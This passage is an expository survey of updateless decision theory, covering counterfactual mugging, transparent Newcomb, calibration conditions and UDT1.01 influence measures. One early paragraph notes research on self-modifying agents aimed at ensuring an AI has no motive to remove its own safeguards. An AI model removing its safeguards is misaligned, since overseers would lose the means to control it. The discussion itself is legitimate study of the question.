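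Soto says that an agent whose performance never improves when it gains the power to make commitments would have to be completely updateless, and he doesn't think the benefit justifies this. He expects that agents in practice could find many kinds of information that are safe to act on, given what they already know about the world. Nesov's problem stipulates that the coin is fair and Omega is honest, so the question of a poor prior doesn't arise.

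### Choosing before the toss and after it

The usual argument for paying appeals to consistency over time. Nesov points out that an agent that hears about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party, under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. On tails, it would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would pay, and Omega would predict this. Before the toss, an updateful agent that maximises expected utility would pay up to $4,950 for this contract.

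Now suppose the contract costs $10. The updateful agent ends up with $9,990 on heads and loses $110 on tails. An agent that pays when asked gets $10,000 or loses $100, so it is $10 better off however the coin lands. Dynamic arguments in decision theory appeal to this kind of loss. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, outlines a well-known argument in two steps. People who don't maximise expected utility violate certain axioms, and people who violate the axioms are disposed to make sequences of choices guaranteed to leave them worse off than they could have been. The updateful agent maximises expected utility at each moment, yet it still pays for a contract it would not need if it could rely on its later self.

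A commenter under Demski's post extends the argument to agents that can rewrite themselves. If someone offers an agent the chance today to become the sort of agent that pays tomorrow, it should accept under ordinary expected utility theory. The commenter concludes that an AI wouldn't keep an updateful theory for long. Demski and colleagues study which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, aiming to ensure that an AI system has no motive to remove its own safeguards. An updateful agent that expected such offers and could change itself in time would not keep its disposition to refuse Omega.

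These arguments concern an agent that chooses before the toss. In Nesov's problem, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. It never bought a contract, so nobody has taken $10 from it. Refusing yields $0 either way, while paying yields $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Neither policy is better in both cases, so refusing is no longer a guaranteed loss. Dynamic consistency doesn't settle the matter, because this agent had no earlier plan to keep to. It can truthfully say that it would have committed to pay if someone had asked in time. A person whose house has not burned down can likewise say that they would have bought insurance last year, but they don't owe anyone the premium.

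Some comments on Nesov's post try to close this gap. One asks the agent to imagine Omega saying that it would have handed over $10,000, but its simulation showed that the agent would refuse to pay. The agent would then wish it had been the sort of agent that pays, and being that sort of agent means paying when the time comes. A reply in the same discussion objects that the two situations are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and the agent knows which one it is in.

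Another commenter imagines a lottery with only two tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. The seller calls while you are out, and your friend Bob spends $100 on one of the tickets for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay Bob, and the commenter suggests that Omega's request is no different. But others point out that you have a long friendship with Bob and may want favours from him in future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without these differences, the story gives much less support to paying Omega.

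A symmetric version of the game restores the guaranteed loss without giving the agent any warning. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gains nothing. This is a good reason to pay in the symmetric game, but an agent can accept it and still refuse in Nesov's. An agent that pays on tails in the symmetric game receives $10,000 in the world it is actually in if it would also pay on heads, whereas in Nesov's game it receives nothing in that world for paying.

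The gap is widest if Omega tossed the coin before the agent existed. No earlier version of the agent was ever uncertain about the result, so none would have wanted to bind itself to pay. An updateless agent can still pay because it judges policies by its prior, even if it never actually held that prior as a belief. Someone who rejects this way of judging policies is therefore not going against what a past self wanted.

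Even an agent's own earlier preferences are harder to appeal to when the "coin" is a fact the agent could work out. Demski considers a mugging that depends on whether some very large number is prime. An agent that uses every test it knows may find the answer and lose its reason to pay, but if it uses none, it may not understand the game well enough to choose sensibly. He finds no clear line between thinking too much and too little before picking a policy, and he allows that decision theorists may have to stop requiring that an agent always endorse its own way of deciding.

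## Transparent Newcomb: when the policy decides what will be observed

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy affected a payoff, but the coin was fair whatever the policy was. In transparent Newcomb, the policy affects what the agent is likely to see. A predictor sets out two open boxes. The small one always contains $1,000. The large one contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small box behind, and nothing otherwise. The agent looks into both boxes and then takes either both or only the large one.

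The large box is closed in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. People who would take both boxes argue that the contents can no longer change, so taking the small box adds $1,000 whatever the large box contains. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both in realistic versions of the ordinary problem. The case for taking both looks even stronger when the agent can see a million dollars in the large box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) asks why anyone would leave $1,000 in plain view.

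### What the predictor considers

The problem needs one more detail. Suppose an agent plans to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Either prediction about this agent would come true, so we can't tell whether the predictor fills the box. An agent with the opposite plan would make either prediction false.

To avoid this, we can specify which observation the predictor considers. In the "full" variant, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also uses, the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. In the "empty" variant, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give these results:

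| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | "Full" variant | "Empty" variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Sees full, gets $1,000,000 | Sees full, gets $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | Sees full, gets $1,000,000 | Sees empty, gets $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | Sees empty, gets $0 | Sees full, gets $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Sees empty, gets $1,000 | Sees empty, gets $1,000 |

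Demski thinks the choice of variant matters little on most theories, but it changes the best policy. In the "empty" variant, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full and to leave $1,000 behind when it is empty. The agent never actually has to leave the $1,000, because the predictor fills the large box.

A fallible predictor gives every policy some chance of meeting either observation. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoffs in the "full" variant are:

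- leave the small box only when the large one is full: $990,010
- always leave the small box: $990,000
- always take both: $11,000
- leave the small box only when the large one is empty: $10,010

Under the best policy, the agent finds the million 99 per cent of the time and takes the $1,000 the rest of the time. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 in the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor errs and $1,000 otherwise. For the ordinary problem with the same accuracy, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Seeing inside the large box adds only $10 to the best policy's expected payoff, because the agent can then take the $1,000 when the large box is empty.

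The predictor can be much less accurate than this. At these stakes, leaving the small box behind when the large one is full is the better policy once accuracy exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

### When the branches have to be ranked

The medical decision separated into one problem for each test result because it met the probability condition and the payoff condition. Transparent Newcomb meets the payoff condition, since what the agent earns in a branch depends only on what it takes there. The probability condition fails. In the "full" variant, the chance of seeing a full box is 0.99 if the policy leaves the small box in that case and 0.01 if it takes both. The value of a policy is

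EU(π) = P(full | π) × V(full, π(full)) + P(empty | π) × V(empty, π(empty)).

An updateful agent that sees a full large box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An updateless agent also counts how its policy affects the probability that the large box is full. Switching from "always take both" to leaving the small box when the large one is full raises that probability by 98 percentage points. Because a full box adds $1,000,000, this gains $980,000 on average. Leaving the small box then gives up $1,000 whenever the large one is full, which costs $990 on average, so the net gain is $979,010.

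In transparent Newcomb, the agent needs to know how good each branch is as a whole. In the insurance contract and counterfactual mugging, it needed only an exchange rate between utilities in the two branches, and adding a constant to every utility in one branch would not have changed its choice. Suppose a full large box also brings a lawsuit that costs the agent $1.1 million, whichever boxes it takes. The expected value of "leave the small box only when the large one is full" falls to −$98,990, while that of "always take both" falls to $0, making it the best policy. The lawsuit wouldn't affect an updateful agent's choice, because taking both is still exactly $1,000 better within the full branch. It changes the updateless agent's choice because that agent would now rather see an empty box.

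This is different from wanting good news for its own sake. The patient in the medical example also hoped for a particular observation, a negative test. Suppose the patient could bribe the laboratory to report a negative result whatever the sample showed. The negative branch would become certain, but its expected utility would fall from about 98.6 to 90, because it would now include all the cases where the patient is sick. The patient would lose the 3.6 units that the test was worth. Making a good observation more probable is an improvement only if the worlds where it occurs stay as good as before. In transparent Newcomb they do, because the agent sees a million dollars only when the predictor has put the money in the box.

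An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal agent does, even though evidential decision theory is the theory most often accused of chasing good news. The reason is the same as in counterfactual mugging: once the agent has seen the million, leaving the small box is no longer evidence of anything good.

A causal agent conditions its model of the world on what it sees. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent instead uses the observation to identify a variable, the output of its own decision function on that input. It imagines the variable taking different values and lets the prediction vary with it. This calculation requires a graph of what depends on that output, and *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general way to construct one.

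### Acts and policies

Someone who takes both boxes can accept all these figures. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes an action theory, which is about choosing the best action, from a policy theory, which is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read it directly. He adds an agent theory, which is about physically building an agent, where limits on computation also matter. On this view, taking both boxes is the best act for an agent looking at a full box, and leaving the small box is part of the best policy. The updateful and updateless theories don't conflict because they answer different questions.

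*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues for a similar separation. Rachel, who takes both boxes, envies the disposition that got Irene the million, not Irene's choice to take one box. Rachel would most like to have that disposition and still take both boxes. The post also adapts a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about Tom, who is visibly disposed to carry out his threats however much doing so harms him. This disposition could benefit Tom if everyone gave in to him, but that wouldn't make it sensible for him to carry out a threat that would ruin him.

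The disagreement is partly about how to score a decision. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational in a Newcomb case because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Philosophers call the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, which *Newcomb University* traces through the literature on causal decision theory. A causal theorist can answer that the richer agents had better options. That is true of the transparent version, where the one-boxer usually sees a million dollars and the two-boxer usually sees an empty box. But the agents' own policies produced this difference, and an updateless theorist sees no reason to treat it as bad luck.

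### Demski's definition of a decision problem

Demski rejects the conciliatory view because he thinks it mistakes a single decision-point for a whole decision problem. A decision-point consists of a subjective state (which contains the agent's beliefs and values) and a set of available actions. It is all an adviser needs to tell someone what to do next. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. Demski defines a decision problem as a function, possibly a random one, from decision procedures to outcomes. The outcome can depend on what the procedure does at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but not on the procedure's code.

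In the "full" variant with a perfect predictor, the function first presents the procedure with a hypothetical full large box and records its answer. It fills the real large box only if the answer was to leave the small box, then presents the procedure with the result. A causal procedure answers "take both", so it finds the real box empty and gets $1,000. A causal theorist would advise taking both boxes when the large one is full, but anyone who would follow that advice never finds the real box full. An updateless procedure answers "leave the small box" and gets $1,000,000.

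This seems to make transparent Newcomb defective in the same way as the Smoking Lesion. In that example, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Once we know whether someone has the lesion, whether they smoke is no further evidence about cancer. You would enjoy smoking whether or not you were going to get cancer, so causal decision theory recommends smoking. Philosophers commonly say that evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Others argue that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing further from giving in to it, so an evidential agent would smoke too.

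Demski worries about the statistics. If everyone followed causal decision theory and knew it, everyone would smoke, and smoking could not be more common among people with the lesion. A causal agent who knows how it decides must therefore either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to it. We can't put such an agent into the problem as described. By contrast, the function for transparent Newcomb returns a result for any procedure.

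### Two ways to be calibrated

Demski thinks it is unfair to describe a problem incorrectly to an agent and then blame it for a wrong answer. He therefore proposes two conditions under which the agent's beliefs match the problem, and they favour different decision theories.

Observation calibration links each consultation of the procedure to an observation and requires the probabilities in the agent's subjective state to equal the true probabilities given that observation, unless the observation has probability zero. Transparent Newcomb satisfies this condition because, if a procedure takes both boxes and the predictor is perfect, seeing a full box has probability zero, so the condition doesn't apply when the predictor asks what the procedure would do on seeing one. The Smoking Lesion violates the condition for a causal agent, whose beliefs about smokers don't match how similar smokers behave.

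Subjective-state calibration is stricter about hypothetical questions. Whenever a subjective state occurs in a run, including inside the predictor's reasoning, its probabilities must match what is true in the runs where it occurs. The simple version of transparent Newcomb fails this test because the predictor can present the state "the large box is full" in a world where the box is empty. Demski repairs it by having the predictor present "I see what appears to be a full box" instead, which lets the predictor ask its question without deceiving the agent it imagines. The agent must then assign accurate probabilities to being real and to being imagined.

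If we accept observation calibration and score procedures by their average result, updateless decision theory is optimal. An agent that follows it leaves the small box and pays in counterfactual mugging. Subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories, because it requires the agent to have the information it needs to decide well after updating. Demski prefers observation calibration because it is more general. Almost any problem that satisfies subjective-state calibration can be reinterpreted as satisfying observation calibration in a larger probability space, while the reverse seems to require limits on powerful predictors. He says he might come to see the two as equally expressive.

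The conciliatory theorist can still resist at the scoring step. Averaging over the whole problem already judges a procedure by its policy, and someone who cares about acts never agreed to that. Demski's further argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with shared purposes, much as an animal's organs work together, so good advice shouldn't set its parts against each other. If an agent expected to face the boxes, advice to take both sets it against its earlier self. This gives a reason to want one standard for acts and policies, at least for an agent whose purposes stay the same. (Demski also sketches how uncertainty about values could make updateful behaviour appropriate.)

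### The missing prior and other objections

Demski concedes that updateless theory defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not one procedure that does best on all of them. His decision problems don't include a prior, so the procedure has to supply its own. Causal and evidential theories can recommend an action from the decision-point alone, although causal theory also needs causal information. An updateless agent also has to weigh the predictors it might have met instead, as it did with No-mega. This is a minor problem if the agent already has a prior, and Demski suggests that the subjective state could include the prior alongside the updated beliefs. He still counts it as a real difficulty to say what an agent's prior is in practice, including which mathematical truths it should already know.

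A commenter on his essay had the opposite intuition about the two examples. The commenter found the Smoking Lesion fairly well defined, because the correlation between smoking and cancer is imperfect and a person with a strong urge to smoke may resist it. With a perfect and honest predictor, however, the commenter argued that an agent that sees a full box cannot take both, so taking both shouldn't count as an option. This is a fair complaint about perfect prediction, but it has less force when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes both then sees a full box in one case out of a hundred, and the two policies still earn $11,000 and $990,010.

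Another commenter noticed that in Demski's example, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but the agent sees an empty one. The commenter wrote that such an agent should obviously take both boxes, and should leave the small box only on seeing both full. This is right for the "full" variant, where leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains nothing. But in the "empty" variant, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box empty.

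In an earlier exchange, a critic told Demski that an agent can't literally make its situation inconsistent, because any situation it is in must be consistent. Demski replied with an example in which Omega cooks only meals that it predicts a dinner guest will eat, so a guest who is served pudding can infer that they will eat it. A guest who dislikes pudding should still be disposed to refuse it, because Omega will then never serve it. The critic preferred to say that a program can respond to an input representing a situation it could never be in. On either wording, the guest's policy of refusing pudding reduces the probability of being served it to zero.

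It remains unclear how much credit a theory deserves for avoiding a problem. Demski usually, though not always, counts it in a procedure's favour that the procedure can't be put into a problem. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational and may not know how they decide. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett argues that someone choosing a decision theory to program into an AI can fairly dismiss a problem the AI would never face, but someone looking for the ideal theory of rationality can't dismiss it on those grounds. He nonetheless proposes a causal theory in which agents choose policies and refuse to condition on some observations. He considers this refusal essential if predictions are to matter, and a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

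### Inside the predictor's simulation

An agent could decline to update and still overlook its influence on what it sees. In one proposal, an updateless evidential agent supposes "if I see this, I do that" while keeping the probability of the observation fixed. This works when the agent can't influence the observation, as with the weather. In transparent Newcomb, the agent would wrongly conclude that its choice can't affect whether the box is full. One remedy is to treat the agent and the copy in the predictor's head as two instances whose choices are linked, but then the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are.

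An updateful agent can also reach the best policy if it thinks it might be a copy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine causal agents that are unsure whether they are real or part of the predictor's simulation. Suppose an agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's large box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. As long as it cares about the real agent's winnings, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

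The same reasoning works with open boxes. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates an agent who sees the large box full. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, the real box will be empty, so an agent that sees a full one can infer that it is in the simulation. It then has reason to abandon its policy, because leaving the small box would cause the predictor to supply the million. If its policy is to leave the small box, the simulated and real agents both see a full box. If the agent assigns probability one half to being in the simulation, and the real agent would take the $1,000 beside an empty box, leaving the small box is better by 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,000, so the updateful agent can keep to this policy. Demski's stricter calibration condition requires this doubt about being real.

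When the predictor is less accurate, the agent has to decide how likely it is to be simulated. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the predictor in the ordinary problem tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the large box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that one. The prediction is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent appears once on heads and twice on tails, and a rule called thirding gives these three positions equal probability. For a causal agent, taking one box is then better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667. Judged from the prior, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. This is the causal agent's figure multiplied by 1.5, the expected number of copies of the agent, so taking one box is better on both calculations.

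How far this extends depends on how the predictor's behaviour varies with the probabilities in the agent's policy. The predictor can be modelled exactly as sampling the agent's actions in simulation only if this relationship is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients. If the relationship is continuous, simulation models can approximate it arbitrarily closely. If it is differentiable, the agent can use a simulation model that is accurate for small changes to its policy, or a generalised version of thirding that needs no explicit simulations. These results extend to agents with several possible observations by considering each observation in turn while holding the rest of the policy fixed.

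In the differentiable case, the causal agent can always endorse the best policy while expecting to follow it, but it may be able to endorse other policies too. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. Dorothea faces her twin Theodora, whose behaviour is similar but not identical to hers. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. She could also endorse always betraying her twin, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy. An updateless agent would compare these policies directly and choose 0.88.

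The method can also fail altogether when the relationship is discontinuous, for example when a predictor reacts only to complete certainty. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one discontinuous problem, no reasonable beliefs about being a copy let a causal agent endorse the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, sees its action as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to positions that couldn't occur.

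A predictor might also work without anything like a simulation. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett discusses, a psychologist has correctly predicted 199 of 200 people and may rely on their genes, their childhoods or their answers to inkblot tests. It is hard to believe that you might be a simulation in this psychologist's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that reliably acts as it does, however the prediction works. Critics of such arguments reply that a prediction only has to match your choices, so it needn't be you in any further sense. An updateless agent doesn't have to settle this question, because it only needs to know how the chance of a full box varies with its policy.

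## An unreliable calculator: using an observation as knowledge

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's policy helped determine which branch it would find itself in. Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, also posed a problem in which the agent decides what happens in a branch it is not in. The question is whether the agent can rely on what it has learned in its own branch when deciding for the other.

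An agent taking a test has to answer whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for the agent to work out. It has no reason to expect one answer more than the other. It types the formula into a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time and makes its errors at random. The calculator shows "even", so the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that Q is even and writes "even" on the test sheet.

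Omega then appears and asks about the worlds where the calculator showed "odd" after the agent typed in the same formula on the same occasion. Those worlds differ from the agent's own only in the display and its consequences. Omega will write the agent's chosen answer on the test sheets in those worlds, regardless of what the agent's counterparts would have written. Should the agent choose "even" or "odd"?

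One argument for answering "even" is that arithmetic doesn't depend on what a calculator shows. If Q is even here, it is even in the other worlds too, and the calculators that show "odd" are wrong. The agent is 99 per cent sure that Q is even, so "even" seems 99 per cent likely to be the right answer on those sheets as well. Some commenters on the problem found this obvious.

### Scoring the commands from the prior

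An updateless agent starts with even odds on Q's parity and a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time:

| Q | Display | Prior | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "Even" | 0.495 | Even |
| Even | "Odd" | 0.005 | Even |
| Odd | "Odd" | 0.495 | Odd |
| Odd | "Even" | 0.005 | Odd |

Suppose a correct sheet is worth one point, and the agent writes "even" on its own sheet when the calculator shows "even". Suppose also that the command it would give on seeing "even" determines what Omega writes in every world where the calculator shows "odd". The two possible commands then have these expected scores:

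- tell Omega to write "odd": 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99
- tell Omega to write "even": 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.50

The second command puts "even" on every sheet, so the calculator has no effect on what the agent writes. That answer is right when Q is even, which is half the time.

Q has the same parity in every world, as the tempting argument assumes, but the agent doesn't know which parity that is. Most of the prior probability of an "odd" display comes from the possibility that Q is odd. The 99 per cent figure is the probability that Q is even given an "even" display. For the other sheets, the agent needs the probability that Q is even given an "odd" display, which is 1 per cent.

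The agent can work this out without comparing the value of the two branches. Its own answer affects only the "even" branch and its command affects only the "odd" branch, so multiplying the utilities in either branch by 10 wouldn't change either choice. The problem still violates the payoff condition, because what the agent would do after one observation determines the payoff after another.

### Where Omega appears

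A commenter defended the other answer by considering where Omega appears. Suppose Q has the same parity in every possible world, and Omega visits one of those worlds at random. Omega is then 99 times as likely to visit a world where the calculator displays "even" if Q is even as if Q is odd, so the visit is evidence about Q.

If Q is even, the command changes the sheets in the 1 per cent of worlds where the calculator erred. If Q is odd, it changes them in the 99 per cent where the calculator was right. An agent that sees "even" and commands "even" therefore has a 99 per cent chance of correcting 1 per cent of the sheets and a 1 per cent chance of spoiling 99 per cent of them. The expected gain and loss are equal, so both commands score 0.99.

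The commenter compared this to a game in which a player wants white balls and has an urn with 99 white balls and one black one. The player can either leave the urn alone or draw a ball and have all the others changed to match it. Leaving it alone gives 99 white balls, while drawing gives a 99 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of none, which also averages 99. Another commenter preferred "odd" because it avoids the risk of being wrong everywhere, but an agent that maximises the expected number of correct sheets is indifferent to that risk.

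The two sides disagree about whether Omega carries out the command without a visit. If Q is odd, the calculator usually shows "odd", so a randomly placed Omega will usually not meet an agent looking at "even". On the commenter's reading, the agent then gives no command to write "even" on the "odd" sheets. Nesov's scoring assumes that Omega carries out the command the agent would have given, much as it pays on heads in counterfactual mugging according to what the agent would do on tails. Nesov objected that the problem specifies a visit to an "even" world, so the random visit changes the problem. The objection is fair, but specifying the visit doesn't settle what Omega does when nobody sees "even", and the scores depend on this.

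The tempting answer, "even", does win if Omega makes the other world by taking the agent's own and changing only the calculator's display from "even" to "odd". The new display carries no information about Q, so the original reading is still the best evidence and is 99 per cent likely to be right. A commenter distinguished this from the case where Omega repairs an error inside the calculator. If the repaired calculator shows "odd", the answer should be "odd".

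### Which evidence carries over

Evidence from one branch can sometimes be used in another. Suppose the agent checked Q by hand before using the calculator, with a method that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and got "even". The worlds Omega asks about differ from the agent's own only from the display onwards, so the check gave "even" there too. Among worlds where the check gave "even" and the calculator displayed "odd", Q is about ten times as likely to be even as odd, so the agent should now command "even".

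The hand check carries over because both branches share it, whereas the display differs between them. Another participant in the discussion put this in terms of X, the input to Dai's algorithm. If part of X is the same every time the algorithm runs, the algorithm can update on that part in the ordinary way, but it has to treat the rest as something that could have been different.

An agent can go wrong by keeping an observation fixed without updating on it. Suppose an urn contains either 90 per cent red balls and 10 per cent blue, or the reverse, with equal probability. The agent draws a red ball and puts it back. It may draw again, gaining 1 if the colours match and losing 2 if they don't. If the agent treats "match" as meaning "red" but still gives red and blue equal odds, it values another draw at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and declines. But under the prior, two draws match with probability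 0.82, so the policy of drawing again is worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46.

An updateless agent avoids this mistake by keeping the first draw's colour as a variable in its policy. Nesov replied that one still has to set a boundary somewhere and calculate expected utility over the possibilities inside it, or no thought experiment could begin. He added that leaving out terms the agent can't affect doesn't harm its choice. Both points are compatible with the urn example, where the agent errs by fixing the winning colour and then using odds from before it was fixed.

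### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Half of the table for the calculator problem describes something impossible. Q has a definite parity, so either the worlds where it is odd or the worlds where it is even contain a contradiction. The agent still has to give both possibilities some probability because it can't work out which one is impossible.

Nesov posed the problem to ask how learning something by looking at a calculator differs from learning it by thinking. One commenter replaced the formula with a loose coin in a sealed box and the calculator with an unreliable scanner. The worlds where the coin landed the other way contain no contradiction, but the reasoning seems to be the same, and Nesov also saw no important difference. The agent can therefore treat its uncertainty about Q like uncertainty about an ordinary fact, at least for this choice.

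Another commenter argued that thinking is also a use of an unreliable calculator. Someone who works out whether 2 + 2 is even relies on a brain that could be wrong, and if their counterpart's brain had given a different answer, they should want the counterpart's sheet to match that answer. This follows from the same scoring only if the prior gives substantial weight to 2 + 2 being odd. The problem stipulates that the agent has no prior reason to favour either answer to Q, which avoids Demski's difficulty about which mathematical truths a prior should include.

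### Observations and limited attention

The scoring treats an observation as an entry in a policy, but it leaves out that after looking at a calculator, the agent seems to know the answer and can get on with the rest of the test. Nesov explains this by the agent's limited computing power. After an observation, the agent can focus on working out what follows in the branch where that observation occurs and largely ignore the others. Its preferences and its decision problem stay the same.

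Suppose the test has 20 questions like the one about Q, and the calculator gives an "even" or "odd" reading for each, so there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of readings. An agent that writes out its policy in advance needs an entry for every pattern. An agent that waits for the readings can work out only the entry for the pattern it sees and leave the rest to its counterparts. It loses nothing by doing this if each sheet depends only on the readings in its own world.

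The drawback is that the agent can no longer coordinate well with those counterparts. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that considers only the tails branch will refuse to pay and so miss out on the $10,000 on heads. Unlike an agent that has updated, Nesov's agent can in principle bring the other branches back into the calculation. It still has to notice when this is worth doing, which is fairly obvious when Omega makes a request.

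Observations are therefore useful in practice as knowledge. They help the agent focus its thinking on the consequences it is most likely to need, but give it no reason to stop valuing the other worlds.

### Plannable and unplanned observations

Even an agent that tries to plan for every reading will learn things it didn't plan for. In *UDT1.01*, a series of LessWrong posts, Diffractor (2024) counts any data that can affect an agent's actions as an observation. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't.

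In the calculator problem, the display is plannable because the agent can write a table with one entry for "even" and another for "odd". To fill in the table, the agent calculates that commanding "odd" scores 0.99 and commanding "even" scores 0.50. These scores are unplanned observations, because the agent reacts to them but the table has no entry for them.

The agent could add entries to its plan for the figures it might calculate, but it would then have to work out how good each new entry was. That would produce further figures, and so on. Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan its response to everything, because choosing a good plan requires learning things that the plan doesn't cover.

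One possible compromise uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent could run it for a while, use its estimates to choose a policy, and then keep to that policy. It could plan its responses to observations of the environment, but it would use the inductor's estimates without having planned for them. The agent still has to decide when to stop the inductor, as in Demski's mugging about a prime number.

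Thinking for longer is usually helpful because a later choice can depend on more information, just as the patient's treatment could depend on the test result. According to Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later part of the series, this argument for waiting assumes that the agent expects its later estimate of each action's value to be at least as high as the value of committing to that action now. The assumption can fail if an opponent responds to present commitments but can't predict later choices. In Chicken, for example, such an opponent might swerve for a driver who has committed to going straight, but not for one who is still thinking. The assumption can also fail if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong.

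### Measuring influence on other branches

*UDT1.01* aims to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with less computing power. Such an agent needs a way to tell when its action matters in branches it would otherwise ignore, and Diffractor uses influence measures for this.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and receives a sequence of observations, each 0 or 1. A history is a sequence of observations the agent might have received so far. For two histories h and h′, switching from action 0 to action 1 at h′ may change the probability that the next observation after h is 1. This change is the signed influence of h′ on what happens after h. The influence measure of h assigns to each h′ the absolute value of this change. If it assigns 0.03 to h′, switching actions at h′ changes the probability by three percentage points.

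In the "full" variant of transparent Newcomb, for example, suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that leaves the small box when it sees the large one full raises its chance of seeing the large box full from 0.01 to 0.99, an influence of 0.98. What the agent does when it sees the large box empty has no influence on this observation. Counterfactual mugging fits the same definition if receiving the $10,000 counts as an observation. With a perfect predictor, the agent's action after tails has no influence on the coin, but it has an influence of 1 on whether the agent receives the money after heads.

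These numbers are well defined only if the effect of an action at one history doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes elsewhere. Diffractor calls an environment with this property locally affine. If the environment also gives valid probabilities under every policy, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. This is because the observation's probability under a policy that takes the action favouring it at every history exceeds its probability under a policy that always takes the opposite action by the sum of the influences, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

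This limit excludes an extreme case of relying on a bad prior. Suppose the prior gives some weight to an environment that rewards one policy and severely punishes any deviation from it, however late. The agent might follow that policy forever, because no observation could rule out that it was in a counterfactual branch whose actions mattered elsewhere. In such an environment, every action would have a large influence on the start, which the limit does not allow.

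Diffractor also suggests comparing a history's probability with its influence on the start as a rough way to decide what matters most at that history. If the probability is much greater, the agent should mainly try to make things go well from there. If the influence is much greater, the agent's choice will tend to depend on its effects on the start. This comparison doesn't account for how much is at stake. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves the small box when it sees a full large one has a 0.99 chance of reaching that history, and the influence is almost the same, at 0.98. But the agent gains far more from the higher chance of a full box than it loses by leaving the small one.

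Even when the observation probabilities are affine, expected utility may not be. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same as the agent's probability of choosing to fight. Expected utility is therefore

(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

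The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which gives an expected utility of 9/16. Slightly raising the probability of fighting increases expected utility only if the probability is currently below 1/4, and otherwise lowers it. An agent therefore can't judge fighting by the action's influence alone, because it also has to estimate how likely its policy already is to fight.

### Whose estimates to use

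A bounded agent's earlier and later selves may disagree about these influences because they have had different amounts of time to think. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* has the agent use different selves' beliefs for different effects of an action. For effects on its future, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on its past, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected by the decision. For effects on another branch, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur.

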